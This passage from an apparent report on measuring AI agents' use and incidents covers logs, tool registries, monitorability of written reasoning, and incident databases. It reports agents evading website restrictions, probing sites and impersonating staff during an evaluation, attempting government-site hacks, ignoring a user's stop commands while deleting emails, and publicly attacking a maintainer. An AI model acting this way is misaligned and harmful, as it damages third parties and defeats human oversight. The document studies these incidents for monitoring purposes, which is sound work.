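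Ordinary processing can still destroy an exact string, for instance when an agent summarises a page before sending it to the model. The researchers therefore also tested combinations of broader features, such as a page's subject and layout, and found these robust against deliberate evasion. Their test material included generated conversations, downloaded web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, so it is unclear how well the search would work on a provider's live traffic. The method also requires the agent to read something new after the harm is discovered, unless the original text already contained something unique, such as the forged invoice's account number. It fails if the provider has kept no content to search.

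It also fails for an open-weight model run on the software company's own computers. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case because no outside provider sees the requests. Tokens and signed orders would still work, because the agent's software creates them regardless of who runs the model. The bank and the software company could then join their records, but they would have no independent copy of the model's inputs and outputs for checking the company's log. The company can also modify an open-weight model, so its log should include a digest of the exact model file.

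For large private deployments, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could ask customers to prove that they use identifiers or logs. Because a few such companies dominate the market, this would let them see much of society's activity. It would also miss small deployments, such as a workshop that runs one agent on one machine. For those, it remains most practical for the services that receive an agent's requests to ask for an identifier.

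### Privacy and the precision of timestamps

Chan and colleagues point out that records about agents become records about their users as agents take over more of people's errands. Removing names does little to protect users if the records keep exact times. Suppose 10,000 workshops each make 100 payments a month at random times during 160 working hours. The software company publishes its log with a code in place of each workshop's name, times to the second, and no amounts or recipients. A supplier that knows the exact second of one workshop's payment will find, on average, fewer than two other workshops that paid somebody in the same second. If it knows the times of two of that workshop's payments, the chance that even one other workshop matches both is about 1 in 3,000. The supplier can then pick out all the workshop's other entries for the month.

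Rounding the times to the hour would make it much harder for the supplier to identify a workshop. The supplier would then need to know the hours of about a dozen payments to narrow 10,000 workshops down to one or two. But about 6,250 payments would share each hour, so an investigator could no longer use the times to match the log with the bank's log.

A random reference stored by both the bank and the software company avoids this trade-off. It matches the two records exactly, and the company can delete it from any copy it releases. However, if every service sees the same permanent identifier, the bank, the mail service and a wholesaler could combine what they know about the workshop. Meunier and Major advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers and against keys tied to individual people. The software company could instead send each service a new reference for every session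 and keep the list that connects them. That protects the workshop better, but investigators would depend on the company to keep the list and hand it over.

### Written reasoning in the log

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can include that text. It might show that the accounts agent noticed the new account number and accepted the forger's explanation, which the tool calls alone would not reveal. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, judged monitoring this text a promising way to detect intent to misbehave. They also warned that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may become less useful as developers change how they build models.

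In December 2026, AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The monitors they describe are often language models that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

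If written reasoning becomes less informative, investigators will be able to explain fewer failures from logs that rely on it. Deployers should record each action, with the exact inputs to each tool, the permissions in force, the model version and the reply from the receiving service. The reasoning is worth keeping as additional evidence, but an agent may have had bad intent even if the log shows no sign of it. Trends in the reasoning need particular care. If an updated accounts agent writes less before it acts, a company that counts its mentions of suspicious invoices will record fewer, even if the agent detects just as many.

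## What can be observed from outside the companies

University researchers and regulators usually cannot see the software company's or the model provider's logs. But developers publish many of the tools that agents use, coding agents sign some of their work, and websites record the requests they receive. Outsiders can also ask businesses how they use agents.

### From 73,338 candidates to 177,436 tools

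Since the Model Context Protocol (MCP) appeared in November 2024, developers have published thousands of MCP servers, small programs that offer tools to agents. Stein used these servers to estimate what agents can do and which abilities developers want.

Stein collected 73,338 candidate MCP servers from GitHub and the registry Smithery, and removed duplicates and projects that nobody had bookmarked. Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that each remaining entry was a real server and to list its tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

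The same model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read or fetch data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the agent. The accounts agent uses a perception tool to look up a purchase order and an action tool to order the transfer. A tool that checked the invoice's arithmetic would be a reasoning tool. The model also assigned each tool to a field of work and labelled each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. A narrow-purpose server connects to one predefined system, such as a payment company's interface, while a general-purpose server might control a web browser or a whole computer.

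To estimate demand, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, two sites from which programmers install software packages. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. Much of the increase came from tools that control a browser or a computer. Software and IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, while business and finance accounted for 18% of the tools and 5% of downloads.

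Only 36% of the published tools are action tools, and about half are perception tools, which read information. But the servers that developers install most contain many action tools.

### One download, a million payments

Download counts measure how often a tool is installed, which can differ greatly from how often it is used. If the software company installs a payment server once, keeps a copy and makes a million payments with it, NPM records one download. A programmer who starts a fresh virtual machine for every coding job may download the same server a hundred times in a week and hardly use it. Stein therefore relies on trends and relative shares, and warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

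Downloads are also counted per server rather than per tool, so Stein treated each download as one use of every tool on the server. This gives more weight to servers with more tools. If a browser server with 20 action tools and a database server with two perception tools each have one download, action tools make up 20 of the 22 counted uses, or 91%. Part of the rise from 27% to 65% could therefore reflect the popularity of servers that split their work into many small actions, such as clicking and typing. A shift towards browser control is a real change in what agents can do, but the 65% is not the share of agents' tool calls that change something.

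Thirteen servers account for 79.3% of the NPM downloads in the study, about 6% each on average, so mislabeling one popular server could shift a result by several percentage points. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and a few such errors could explain much of that increase.

Smithery records actual uses of the servers it makes available, which gives a partial check on the download counts. IT tools made up about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads from NPM and PyPI. The downloads therefore seem to overstate software work somewhat, though Smithery's users are probably also more technical than people in jobs such as bookkeeping.

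About half of the downloads came from the United States. This figure covers only PyPI, which is most popular in Western countries. It is also based on the internet address of the computer that fetched the package, so if a Portuguese firm runs its agent on a rented machine in Virginia, the download counts as American.

### When people disagree about the labels

Stein asked 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning to label 100 tools or servers each, without showing them the model's answers. Their agreement with each other matters as much as their agreement with the model, because there may be no clear right answer where people disagree. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

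| Label | Agreement between people and model | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action (tools) | 81% | 0.7 |
| Field of work (tools) | 74% | 0.57 |
| Field of work (servers) | 78% | 0.32 |
| Payment functions (servers) | 83% | 0.42 |
| Narrow or general purpose (servers) | 72% | 0.3 |

The main finding, the shift towards action tools, relies on the label that people apply most consistently. The labels for field of work are less reliable than their 78% agreement rate suggests. Because 68% of servers fall under software and IT, a labeller who always chose that field would agree with the model 68% of the time. Software would still be the largest field despite labelling errors, but the figures for small fields such as healthcare, which has about 1% of the tools, could be far off.

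### Payment servers and the Bank of England

AISI, where Stein works, has been developing this kind of monitoring with the Bank of England, as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. The regulators worry, among other things, that agents could move money on a large scale through channels with little oversight and few ways to reverse a payment, such as cryptocurrency. Because the tools are public, researchers can use the method without records from banks or AI companies.

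Claude graded each server on a scale of payment autonomy. The lowest grade went to servers without payment functions. The middle grades went to servers that only display payments, create a payment link without completing the payment, or pay through a company such as PayPal. The highest grade went to servers that move the money directly, for example in cryptocurrency. Stein found a trend towards servers of this last kind.

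Payment servers seem to have grown along with everything else on MCP. Between January 2025 and February 2026, their number rose about 34-fold, from 47 to 1,578, while the number of public tools of all kinds rose about 36-fold, from 4,888 to roughly 177,000. The increase in payment servers therefore does not show that developers turned to payments in particular.

The count of 1,578 payment servers in February 2026 is also uncertain, and the true number might have been well above or below it. Payment servers are about 8% of the servers in the data, while the people who checked the model's labels disagreed with it in 17% of cases. If they checked an ordinary random sample, disagreements were about twice as common as payment servers. A steady error rate could not produce the 34-fold rise by itself.

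Stein proposes that regulators use registries as an early scan to decide where to send interviewers or which companies to ask for usage data. There is some evidence that registries give early notice. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A server for cryptocurrency wallets on the exchange Coinbase appeared three months before the official one. Both examples are tools that caught on, so to judge how reliable the warning is, a regulator would also need to know how many equally promising servers did not.

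### Tools that never appear on a list

The software company in the invoice example would probably write its own connection to the bank and keep it private. The accounts agent, like any other internal tool, would then be missing from Stein's data. The most consequential tools may well be missing too, since a bank has little reason to publish software that can move its customers' money.

General-purpose tools cause a different problem. An agent with browser control can log in to the bank's website and pay the forged invoice there, but a registry would show only that somebody downloaded a browser tool. Stein's instructions to the model use a general computer-control server as an example of a server with no payment function. As such tools take a larger share of downloads, registries reveal less about what agents do. Stein suggests also tracking published "skills", which are written workflows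 for using an agent's tools to do a specific job. Neither method would capture tools that an agent writes for itself when it needs them.

The lists also go out of date. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested remotely hosted servers from 1,869 projects on Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% by the twelfth. In a separate collection of 515 servers, developers had changed 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and dropped another 22.1%. Stein read each server's description only once, in October 2025 or February 2026. A running total of published tools therefore probably includes many that no longer work, and the descriptions of working tools may be wrong.

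Websites can also publish information for agents, such as whether they run an MCP server. In *Measuring the Agentic Web, Part 1*, Davis (2026) checked two million web domains for such information in the places where proposed standards put it. Only about 1,300 of the million most popular sites had any. This suggests that on nearly all popular sites an agent has to use the pages built for people, which makes agents harder to count, though it does not show how many agents visit.

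### Signatures in public code

Programmers keep much open-source software in public repositories, which record every change. Some coding agents leave evidence there by naming themselves as co-author of a change or by working through their own accounts. Developers also leave evidence when they store settings files for their agents alongside the code or mention an agent in the notes on a change.

Stein searched the MCP servers' repositories for all of these and counted a project as AI-assisted if any one turned up. For the time trend, Stein counted only evidence from a project's first 30 days. The share of new servers with such evidence rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code was the most likely agent in 69% of the AI-assisted projects.

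The 62% is a share of projects, and one co-authored change in a thousand is enough for a project to count. A settings file shows that somebody prepared to use an agent, but they may not have gotten any code from it. People who build tools for agents are also more likely than other programmers to use agents, so the figure does not represent public code in general.

Differences between products are even harder to interpret. An agent that signs every change will look more popular than one that signs nothing, even if equal numbers of programmers use them. If programmers switched from the agent that signs nothing to the one that signs, the measured share of AI-assisted code would rise even though no more programmers were using agents. Claude Code's 69% therefore reflects both its popularity and how reliably it leaves a trace.

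Many uses of AI leave no visible trace. Code that a programmer copies from a chatbot has no signature, and combining several changes into one can hide the co-author lines. To estimate how much the method misses, Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the introductory pages of 197 projects. The detector flagged 85 projects, and the search for traces flagged 55, including 24 of those 85. Stein takes this to mean that the traces capture 28% of the projects with AI-written pages, and that the method is conservative.

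That overlap is no larger than chance would produce. If the two signals were unrelated, the expected number in common would be 85 × 55 ÷ 197 = 23.7. As Stein notes, the detector analyzes the documentation while the traces concern the code, and a programmer may well use AI for only one of them. The search probably misses a lot of AI-assisted code, but this test cannot show how much. A better test would take projects whose developers recorded which changes an agent made, and count how many of those changes the search finds.

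Outside researchers who have identified an agent's code change can inspect the exact text, along with any comments and later corrections. They can't do the same for an agent's payments, because those records stay in private bank logs, whether or not the payments are signed.

### Agents in the records of a scanning service

Some agents have accidentally left public evidence of their activity. The web service urlquery visits addresses that users submit, checks them for security threats and publishes many of the results. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), an investigation by the non-profit research lab Transluce, identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The agents appear to have used the service to fetch pages they could not reach themselves.

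The researchers had to infer from behaviour that these visitors were agents. On 6 March 2026, one visitor looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally put a custom program into a web address. It tried a new method after each failure, whereas a simple download script would have repeated the same request or stopped. The same technique later appeared in thousands of scans. Many shared targets with a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own, and traffic from the scans fell sharply on the same day as that group's activity elsewhere. The researchers are less confident about some simpler scans from November 2025.

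This method finds only agents that behave strangely, because an agent that opened one page, read it and left would look like any other user of the service. Nobody can therefore use the 30,000 scans to estimate how many agents browse the web or what share of them misbehave. The records also exclude private scans. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the three hacking attempts they found had succeeded, but could not rule it out.

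Asymmetric Security met the same limit when it spent 48 hours investigating related activity using only public data. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reported that the agents had accessed 55 targeted sites and that most of the data they collected was public. But some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, the firm's own account, concluded that public information alone could not rule out access to sensitive data. Ruling it in or out would require records from the websites or the agents' operator.

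Outside observers may also be unable to tell from an agent's behaviour whose agent it was. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list of cases, includes searches of historical newspapers where neither the model nor the operator is known. Another entry does name the models, including Grok 4.5, that tried to get past websites' restrictions during public benchmark runs.

### What a website's own log adds

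A website's log normally records the time of each request, the internet address it came from, the page requested and any name the visiting program gives. The owner can count agents that give an honest name or sign their requests. The owner has to judge from behaviour which other visitors are agents, as Transluce did, but can use every request to the site, not just those that reached a public record.

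In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes three events on its own website in October 2026. Agents probed the site and impersonated staff during a third-party alignment evaluation, but accessed no private data. Epoch AI names the company involved as Trajectory Labs.

Evaluators are responsible for keeping test agents away from other people's systems, and an evaluator that keeps full transcripts has a good chance of noticing a breach. It may still miss one, as Anthropic did for about seven months with its January incident. The website's log is a second record that does not depend on the evaluator's diligence, but it covers only one site, so it cannot show whether the same agents probed others.

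A log is also of little use if nobody recognises what is in it. Transluce's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education site. Agents made more than 200,000 requests to the site on 17 June, according to *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days later, and the department's review found no evidence of an effect on its services. The data the agents were seeking appeared to match a question in a Google benchmark, so this too may have been a test.

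The researchers worked from the records of urlquery and a Portuguese web archive, which agents had used to send requests and retrieve data. When an agent works through such a service, the target's log usually shows the service's address instead of the agent operator's. A website that blocks or counts visitors by address would then attribute the agent's requests to the service.

The number of requests is the right measure of the load on the department's site, but it would greatly exaggerate how many people had sent an agent there. If 10,000 people had each loaded 20 pages of the site that day, the agents would account for half of all requests, although they may have been working on a single question about schools.

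### Asking the people who run agents

Surveys can cover private tools and internal systems that leave no public trace. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in real use or on trial. In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the agent. About 8% serve other software instead of people.

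An agent that takes few steps can still be unsafe. The accounts agent makes four tool calls before the bookkeeper sees the result, and the third sends the money. A more useful survey question would be whether a person intervenes before any irreversible action.

The sample is small and unlikely to be typical. The 68% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if all 86 had answered and were a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks, online courses and conferences on agents, and some companies' policies barred their teams from giving interviews. Each system counts once, whether it has a few hundred users or a million a day. The answers date from 2025, and the longest turns in Claude Code have grown considerably since then.

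The survey's results on what agents are used for are also very different from those of the other sources. Respondents could name several fields, and 44% named finance and banking, nearly as many as named technology. The table compares the share of software work in several sources. All figures except the survey's come from Stein's own data or from studies that Stein compiled. The categories are similar but not identical across sources.

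| Source | Unit | Share for software or technology |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's browser agent | Requests | 30% |
| Pan and colleagues | Deployed systems | 48% |
| Anthropic's API | Uses | 52% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | 58% |
| Public MCP tools | Published tools | 67% |
| Public MCP servers | Downloads | 90% |

These figures can all be right because they count different things. A bank may have one agent that answers staff questions and another that writes code. A survey of systems counts the two equally, but the coding agent makes nearly all the tool calls, and the bank's programmers do nearly all the downloading. The survey is the better source for how many industries agents have reached, because the download figures would make agents look like little more than a tool for programmers.

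Pan and colleagues also found that 75% of teams use expert feedback or comparisons between versions instead of formal benchmarks. Many deployers therefore could not give a regulator a failure rate even if they wanted to.

Interviews can explain behaviour that a log only records. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. But they found reviewing hard, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A log would not distinguish these developers from ones who had read every line.

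Twelve of the 17 participants work at Microsoft, which also employs the researchers. Developers elsewhere hesitated to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition between companies. The five participants from other companies described similar experiences, but they are too few to show whether supervision is better or worse outside Microsoft.

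## Counting incidents from public reports

Surveys and interviews reach only the people researchers think to ask. Public incident databases include a case only if someone makes it public and a curator adds it. Their entries describe particular failures in detail, unlike the totals AI companies publish, but they are a small and unrepresentative sample of the failures that occurred.

### From a lost payment to a database entry

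Suppose that in one year agents pay 1,000 forged invoices and delete 1,000 folders that programmers wanted to keep. The figures in this example are invented. A case reaches a database only if somebody notices it, attributes it to an agent and publishes it, and a curator then accepts it.

| Step | Forged invoices paid | Folders deleted |
|---|---|---|
| It happened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Somebody noticed | 900 | 900 |
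| Somebody attributed it to an agent | 90 | 800 |
| Somebody made it public | 9 | 80 |
| A curator accepted it | 3 | 40 |

If an agent paid €4,200 to a forger, most workshops would notice the loss when the merchant sent a reminder, but many would blame the forger rather than the agent. A programmer watching a coding agent knows at once that the agent deleted the folder. The database therefore ends up with 13 times as many reports of deletions as of bad payments, although both happened equally often.

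People who know what caused an incident often have reasons not to disclose it. A software company, for example, may lose customers if it admits that its agent paid a criminal. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. Press coverage is also uneven. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media reports miss unreported cases and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

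The last step depends on how curators spend their time. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, many of them about Kosovo because Atherton, an editor of the database, had noticed reports of faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Only 11 of the 148 entries were grouped under agents and cybersecurity, and at least one of those concerned scammers who used Google's Gemini to build phishing sites.

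Entries can also arrive late. On 23 February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and ignored her commands to stop. The database added the case more than two months later.

### What each list accepts

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a second large list, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A newer project, the Loss of Control Observatory, looks for AI systems that act against their users' wishes.

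| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Loss of Control Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public documents, mostly news; anyone may submit one | News articles only | Posts on X with an image or a shared chat |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Language models, with extra review of some cases |
| Inclusion rule | A specific event with harm or near harm that probably needed the AI system to happen | AI led to harm (an incident) or plausibly could (a hazard) | Credible evidence of misaligned or covert conduct in real use, with or without harm |
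| The forged invoice | Accepted if public and if the editor thinks the agent made the difference | Accepted if a news outlet covers it | Rejected as an ordinary error, unless the agent disobeyed or hid something |

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets the rules for the database. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This is hard to answer for the forged invoice, because a bookkeeper might have paid it too. Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A bad transfer that a bank clerk stopped would qualify, but one that the agent's own safeguard blocked usually would not. Editors also leave out failures that stay inside a test, and they prefer official documents and independent reporting to first-hand posts on social media. Submission is voluntary,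 and someone reviews each case before publication (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025).

The OECD monitor relies much more on software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The monitor holds about 18,700 incidents and hazards, while entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached at least 1,697 by September 2026.

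Much of that difference comes from hazards and duplicates. The OECD acknowledges that an article published more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry, so a lawsuit months later may count as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases involving chatbots and self-harm in the US in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained.

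The lists also differ in what one entry represents. When newspapers reported that the Observatory had recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, the OECD monitor filed the story as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, the same story would normally get no entry, because a total does not identify a specific event.

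### 698 incidents from posts on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Observatory with funding from AISI. *Scheming in the wild*, by the Centre's researchers Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), describes the prototype. The researchers wanted to find cases too technical or minor to become news.

The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. An AI system's goals are misaligned if they differ from what its developer or user intends, and its conduct is covert if it hides its actions, aims or abilities from the people overseeing it. However, the study counts "scheming-related" incidents, which need only one of these two properties, so an agent that openly ignores an order to stop is included.

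The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested misbehaviour or alarm, and had an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded 94.6% of them as irrelevant. That left 183,420 posts, which the researchers also call transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 read each post's text and images and scored it from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence, such as a screenshot, of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert and was better explained that way than as an ordinary error. In total, 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

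Merging posts about the same event matters because one event can attract many posts. The attempt to delete Yue's emails accounted for 112. Some duplicates remained after merging. Five posts about the coding service Replit became five incidents, although two were later reports of deletions already on the list and a third was a round-up of several agents' mistakes. One of those deletions appears to be a case that Fortune reported in July 2025, before the study period began. A few such errors hardly change the total of 698 incidents, but an old event can raise a later month's count because the study dates incidents by their posts.

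Most of the incidents were weakly evidenced or minor. Of the 698, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The score mainly measures the strength of the evidence, but high scores also require more serious or strategic conduct. In the case that scored 8, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. A minimum score of 7 would have left 30 incidents, closer to the 44 in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes only cases where agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

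Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm was limited or easy to repair, because agents mainly worked on code and data with backups. Among the exceptions, Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of student submissions, an agent at AWS caused a 13-hour outage, and an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a small sum. The researchers found no catastrophic scheming, and they accept that misunderstood instructions may explain the most damaging cases better than scheming.

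Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the two experts. The researchers chose posts to include examples of each behaviour, so this test cannot show how often Claude gives an irrelevant post a high score. A false-alarm rate of only 0.2% across 183,420 posts would produce about 370 false alarms, or two-fifths of the 895.

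### A fivefold rise with unchanged agents

Between the first and last months of the study, recorded incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. A rise this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but wider use could plausibly explain it. Suppose agents ran 10 million sessions in the first month and misbehaved in one of every 10,000. If 6.5% of those 1,000 cases were recorded, the count would be 65. If agents ran 50 million sessions in the last month and nothing else changed, there would be 5,000 cases and a count of 325, even though the rate of misbehaviour was still one in 10,000.

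Shaffer Shane and colleagues also tested whether the rise came from people simply talking more about AI misbehaviour. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, both much less than the rise in incidents. In their statistical model, incidents grew by about 47% a month. After they adjusted for the volume of both kinds of post, the remaining trend works out at about 27% a month. More talk about AI therefore seems to explain only part of the rise.

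Neither control measures how much people used agents. Both kinds of post include complaints about ordinary chatbots, so if agent use grew faster than chatbot use, incidents could grow faster than posts even if agents behaved no differently. Growth in users of Claude Code and Codex suggests that agents did spread quickly around this time, although those figures do not cover exactly the same months as the study. If reporting habits stayed the same, a 4.9-fold increase in agent use would account for the entire rise in incidents. If people became 1.7 times as likely to publish a case, a 2.9-fold increase would be enough.

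The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more also tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Worse behaviour would produce this, but so would users learning to attach full transcripts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or changed reporting could explain the rise, and that their method cannot reliably track models' tendency to scheme. Their counts are good evidence that people were publishing more well-documented cases, and probably that more cases were happening, but only weak evidence that an agent given the same job had become more likely to misbehave.

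The later counts do not clearly show that agents' behaviour is getting steadily worse. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented July as a record. That may be true for calendar months, but the last 32 days of the original study had 319 incidents, almost exactly the same number per day. If the Observatory's method had not changed, the count fell to about half the March level in June and returned to near that level in July. It seems unlikely that agents' behaviour improved that much and then worsened again within a month. The Observatory relies on what users post on X, as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) notes, so a popular new agent or a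 widely shared story could change the count substantially.

The OECD monitor divides the number of incidents by the volume of all AI news, which roughly corrects for growing press interest in AI, but press interest is a poor measure of how much AI is used. The OECD reports that this share has fallen even though incidents seem to get more media attention. The AI Incident Database compares its work with air safety, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. No public source provides a measure of use for agents comparable to the passenger mile.

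### Estimating the incidents on neither list

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how many incidents both of them missed. Suppose one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 20 appear on both. The second list found 20 of the first list's 100 incidents, or 20%. If it was equally likely to find any other incident, its 80 entries are 20% of the total:

total = 100 × 80 / 20 = 400

The two lists contain 160 different incidents between them, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate implies that another 240 are on neither. The margin of error is wide when the overlap is small. With a standard correction for small numbers, the estimated total is about 390, with a 95% interval from roughly 260 to 510.

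The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists that draw on the same news break this assumption. Suppose 400 incidents happened but only 200 reached the news, and two curators independently choose 100 and 80 incidents from those 200. The expected overlap is then 100 × 80 / 200 = 40, which gives an estimate of 200 incidents. This is too low because the 200 incidents that never reached the news could not appear on either list.

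Estimates are also too low when some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 dramatic incidents and 900 dull ones, and two lists each independently include half of the dramatic incidents and a tenth of the dull ones. Each list then has 140 entries, and 34 incidents appear on both, so the estimate is 576 instead of 1,000. Estimating the two groups separately would give the correct numbers, 100 and 900. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a more elaborate form of this approach, with several reporting systems and a separate estimate of unrecorded incidents for each group.

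Other errors make the estimate too high. The Observatory looks for cases that newspapers ignore, so its list will overlap too little with one based on newspaper reports. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If a researcher recognised only 10 of the 20 shared incidents in the first example, because the lists described the others differently, the estimate would double to 800.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this kind of estimate where the true number was known. The lists were logs of agents' actions, and they lost entries when Theodoro shut down the software that carried them. When the estimate combined the logs with a record of the final state of the systems the agents had changed, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to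 about 90%. When the estimate used only the two logs that went down together, the interval contained the true number in just 10 of the 277 runs. Two databases that depend on the same newspapers have a similar weakness, since they tend to miss the same cases.

Theodoro also found, in tests with simulated losses, that inexact matching could cut the success rate from 95% to 40% without any sign of the problem in the result. Public incident lists have no shared case numbers, so researchers have to match entries by date, product and description. They would also need to apply one definition to both lists, because the Observatory includes cases of disobedience that caused no harm and the AI Incident Database does not.

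A better pair of lists would come from separate sources, such as customers' complaints to banks and failures that deployers found by checking random sessions. If the lists share sources, researchers can still count the distinct incidents across both lists, which is 160 in the first example. The true total is at least that number, provided that the entries are genuine and duplicates have been removed.

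## Estimating what agents change

Measuring what agents change requires an estimate of what would have happened without them, which even a complete list of incidents doesn't provide. Suppose the workshops that use the accounts agent pay 12 forged invoices in a year. If their bookkeepers would have paid 20 without the agent, it prevented eight losses. If they would have paid five, it added seven. An incident database could list all 12 as the agent's failures in either case.

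Economists call the outcome that would have occurred without the agent the counterfactual. For any one workshop,

effect = outcome with the agent − outcome without the agent

Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers estimate the missing one from other workshops, or from the same workshop at another time. They also have to decide what "without the agent" means. The agent may save a bookkeeper an hour a day compared with typing in every transfer, but only ten minutes compared with using the bank's batch-payment software.

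### Four ways to estimate the missing outcome

| Design | Comparison | Main assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | Workshops that a lottery offered the agent, and those it did not | Only chance separates the groups, and neither group affects the other | Workshops with the agent pay bills for workshops without it |
| Staggered introduction | Workshops that already have the agent, and those still waiting for it | The order of introduction is unrelated to other changes | The software company starts with its fastest-growing customers |
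| Similar firms or regions | Adopters and non-adopters, before and after | Both groups would have changed alike without the agent | Adopters hired more staff in the same month |
| Before and after alone | The same workshops at two times | Nothing else changed the outcome | Forgers became more active that year |

A lottery is the most reliable of these because it makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. Some workshops will decline the offer, and dropping them would make the groups differ again. Researchers usually compare all the workshops that received the offer with all those that did not, then divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in the share using the agent. If the offered group saves 30 minutes a week on average, but only 60% of its members use the agent and nobody else does, the average saving per user is 30 / 0.6 = 50 minutes a week. This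 assumes that the offer had no effect on workshops that declined it.

Randomised trials of AI coding tools have produced very different results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a 2025 trial in which agentic tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. Each trial measures the effect only for its own participants, tasks and tools, and the tools have changed a great deal since these trials.

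Trials are also poorly suited to measuring rare harms. If 1,000 workshops each pay 100 invoices a month through the agent, a year-long trial covers 1.2 million invoices. At one loss per million invoices, the researchers should expect about one loss, far too few to compare with the other group. The same trial could measure time saved or late payments quite precisely.

### A worked difference-in-differences

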